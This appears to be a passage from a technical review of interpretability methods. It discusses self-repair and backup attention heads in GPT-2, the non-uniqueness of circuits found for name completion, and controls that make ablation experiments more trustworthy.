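The cat-hat classifier with two cat detectors behaves similarly. Suppose routes A and B each provide 3 units of evidence for "Mary", and the logit takes the larger of the two values. Removing either route alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the logit by 3. Finding no effect from a local ablation therefore does not show that the network doesn't use the concept.

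In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in GPT-2 on their own set of sentences. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backup heads at their normal output, the difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals combined.

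To find backup parts, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them. They then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In the example, removing B has an effect of 0 while A is in place and 3 once A is gone. An irrelevant part has an effect of 0 both times. Testing single parts in the intact network may not distinguish a backup part from an irrelevant one.

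In GPT-2, this method ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 66.5% of the time. As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal hurt performance on the task by a similar amount. Backup heads then ranked higher only 40% of the time, slightly less than chance, so they respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. The method was less reliable in other tests on four kinds of heads, where its ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head carried out. It also requires the researcher to know already which heads are the main ones.

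Some self-repair comes from the rescaling before the final layer. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, if nothing else responds to the removal of a head, the correct logit changes by

(r − 1) × logit + r × (change in the head's direct contribution)

where r is the old scale divided by the new one. If the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and r is 1.02, the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The replacement value affects r. For one head, on the words where it mattered most, r was above 1 in 91% of cases with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rescaling does not explain the backup heads in GPT-2, however. When Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed, their method identified these heads even more reliably.

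Ahmad and colleagues argue that backup parts already counteract the main signal in the intact model, so they may not switch on at all. They varied the main signal gradually in a true-or-false task, and 68 of the 81 parts they tested responded roughly in proportion to it, with no sign of a threshold. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the name-completion circuit did the same, and all seven supported the correct answer less when the main signal was stronger.

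### Different circuits for the same task

In the two-route example, a circuit containing only A reproduces the intact network's logit, and so does one containing only B. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses a similar case and shows that preferring the smallest circuit does not help to choose between them. Intervening on single parts does help, because switching B on when there is no evidence for "Mary" raises the network's logit, and a circuit without B cannot reproduce this increase.

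In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two very different circuits for name completion in GPT-2. After finding the first, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the total, and each chose the correct name every time with everything else set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, an intersection over union of 4.1%, compared with 60–80% for the vision circuits that Żukowska and colleagues found in repeated searches.

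Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that both circuits are active when the model runs normally, but their removal tests make this doubtful. When the first circuit's connections were removed, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names, even though 93% of the second circuit was still in place. If the second circuit were an independent way of doing the task, the model would have stayed accurate. The second circuit may depend on the connections it shares with the first, or it may work only when the rest of the network is inactive.

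Their smallest circuit is easy to read but probably misleading. Its three connections run from the input to the first MLP block, then to one attention head, then to the output. On its own, the circuit chooses the correct name 86.7% of the time. But the attention head, one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, lowers the logit difference in the intact model.

The isolated head probably receives nothing to direct its attention, so it attends equally to every word. It would then lower the logit for "John" twice, because the name appears twice, and the logit for "Mary" only once. In the intact model, the head attends mainly to "Mary", the correct answer, and lowers its logit, so the circuit succeeds by a method that the model does not use.

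The order in which a search goes through the heads also affects which circuit it finds. Chen, Jin and colleagues varied this order in a method that removes connections one at a time. When the method replaced a removed connection's activity with activity from altered sentences, the resulting circuits shared 174 of the 608 connections that appeared in any of them. When it used zeros instead, they shared 302 of 6,951.

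For another method, the two least similar circuits had an intersection over union of 6.4% when the search checked only the answer to the task. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest was 34%, so comparing all the logits ruled out many of the alternative circuits.

Another strict test compares the circuit's errors with the full model's. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), a name-completion circuit matched only 14.2% of the model's mistakes. Optimal ablation did not close the gap, but adding 63 more head-position combinations to the circuit raised the figure to 75.1%.

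Alternative explanations may be more common for some inputs than for others. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that other groups of neurons could often explain an answer when the model was unsure, but less often when it was confident. The different circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable in function.

### Controls for an ablation test

Researchers should say exactly what they removed, at which positions, and what they put in its place. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that studies often don't explicitly state the replacement value, the measure or the reference inputs. Repeating an ablation with a second replacement value is an easy check. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this by repeating its main zero-ablation experiments with averages instead of zeros.

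It also helps to check whether the altered activity stays within its normal range. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the altered activity vectors were 0.91 to 1.10 times their original length, a change about as large as the natural variation between inputs. Interventions at the next position disturbed the activity by a similar amount but had a very different effect on the output, so general disruption could not explain the result. For sparse autoencoders, Sharma's rebuilding control serves a similar purpose.

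Removing random parts of a network shows how much damage to expect from any removal. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit did better than all of its random sets. Gong and colleagues used a stricter comparison than matching by size. They searched 5,000 random sets of heads for those whose removal disturbed the output about as much as removing the name movers did.

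To test for backups, a researcher can remove the known parts, look for others whose effect has grown, and remove those too. In a related test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. For most choices of heads, the results were close. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, almost as much as the original logit difference of 3.56. The circuit therefore still lacked something that the model could use.

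*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining several kinds of evidence, including whether restoring the parts brings the behaviour back and whether the result holds on new examples. For name completion, the new examples should include both orders of the names, because Miller and colleagues found consistently different scores for the two. A search for circuits also needs a nonsense task as a control, such as choosing "when" after women's names and "is" after men's. If the search finds an equally small and accurate circuit for the nonsense task, its success on the real task is weak evidence of how the model works.
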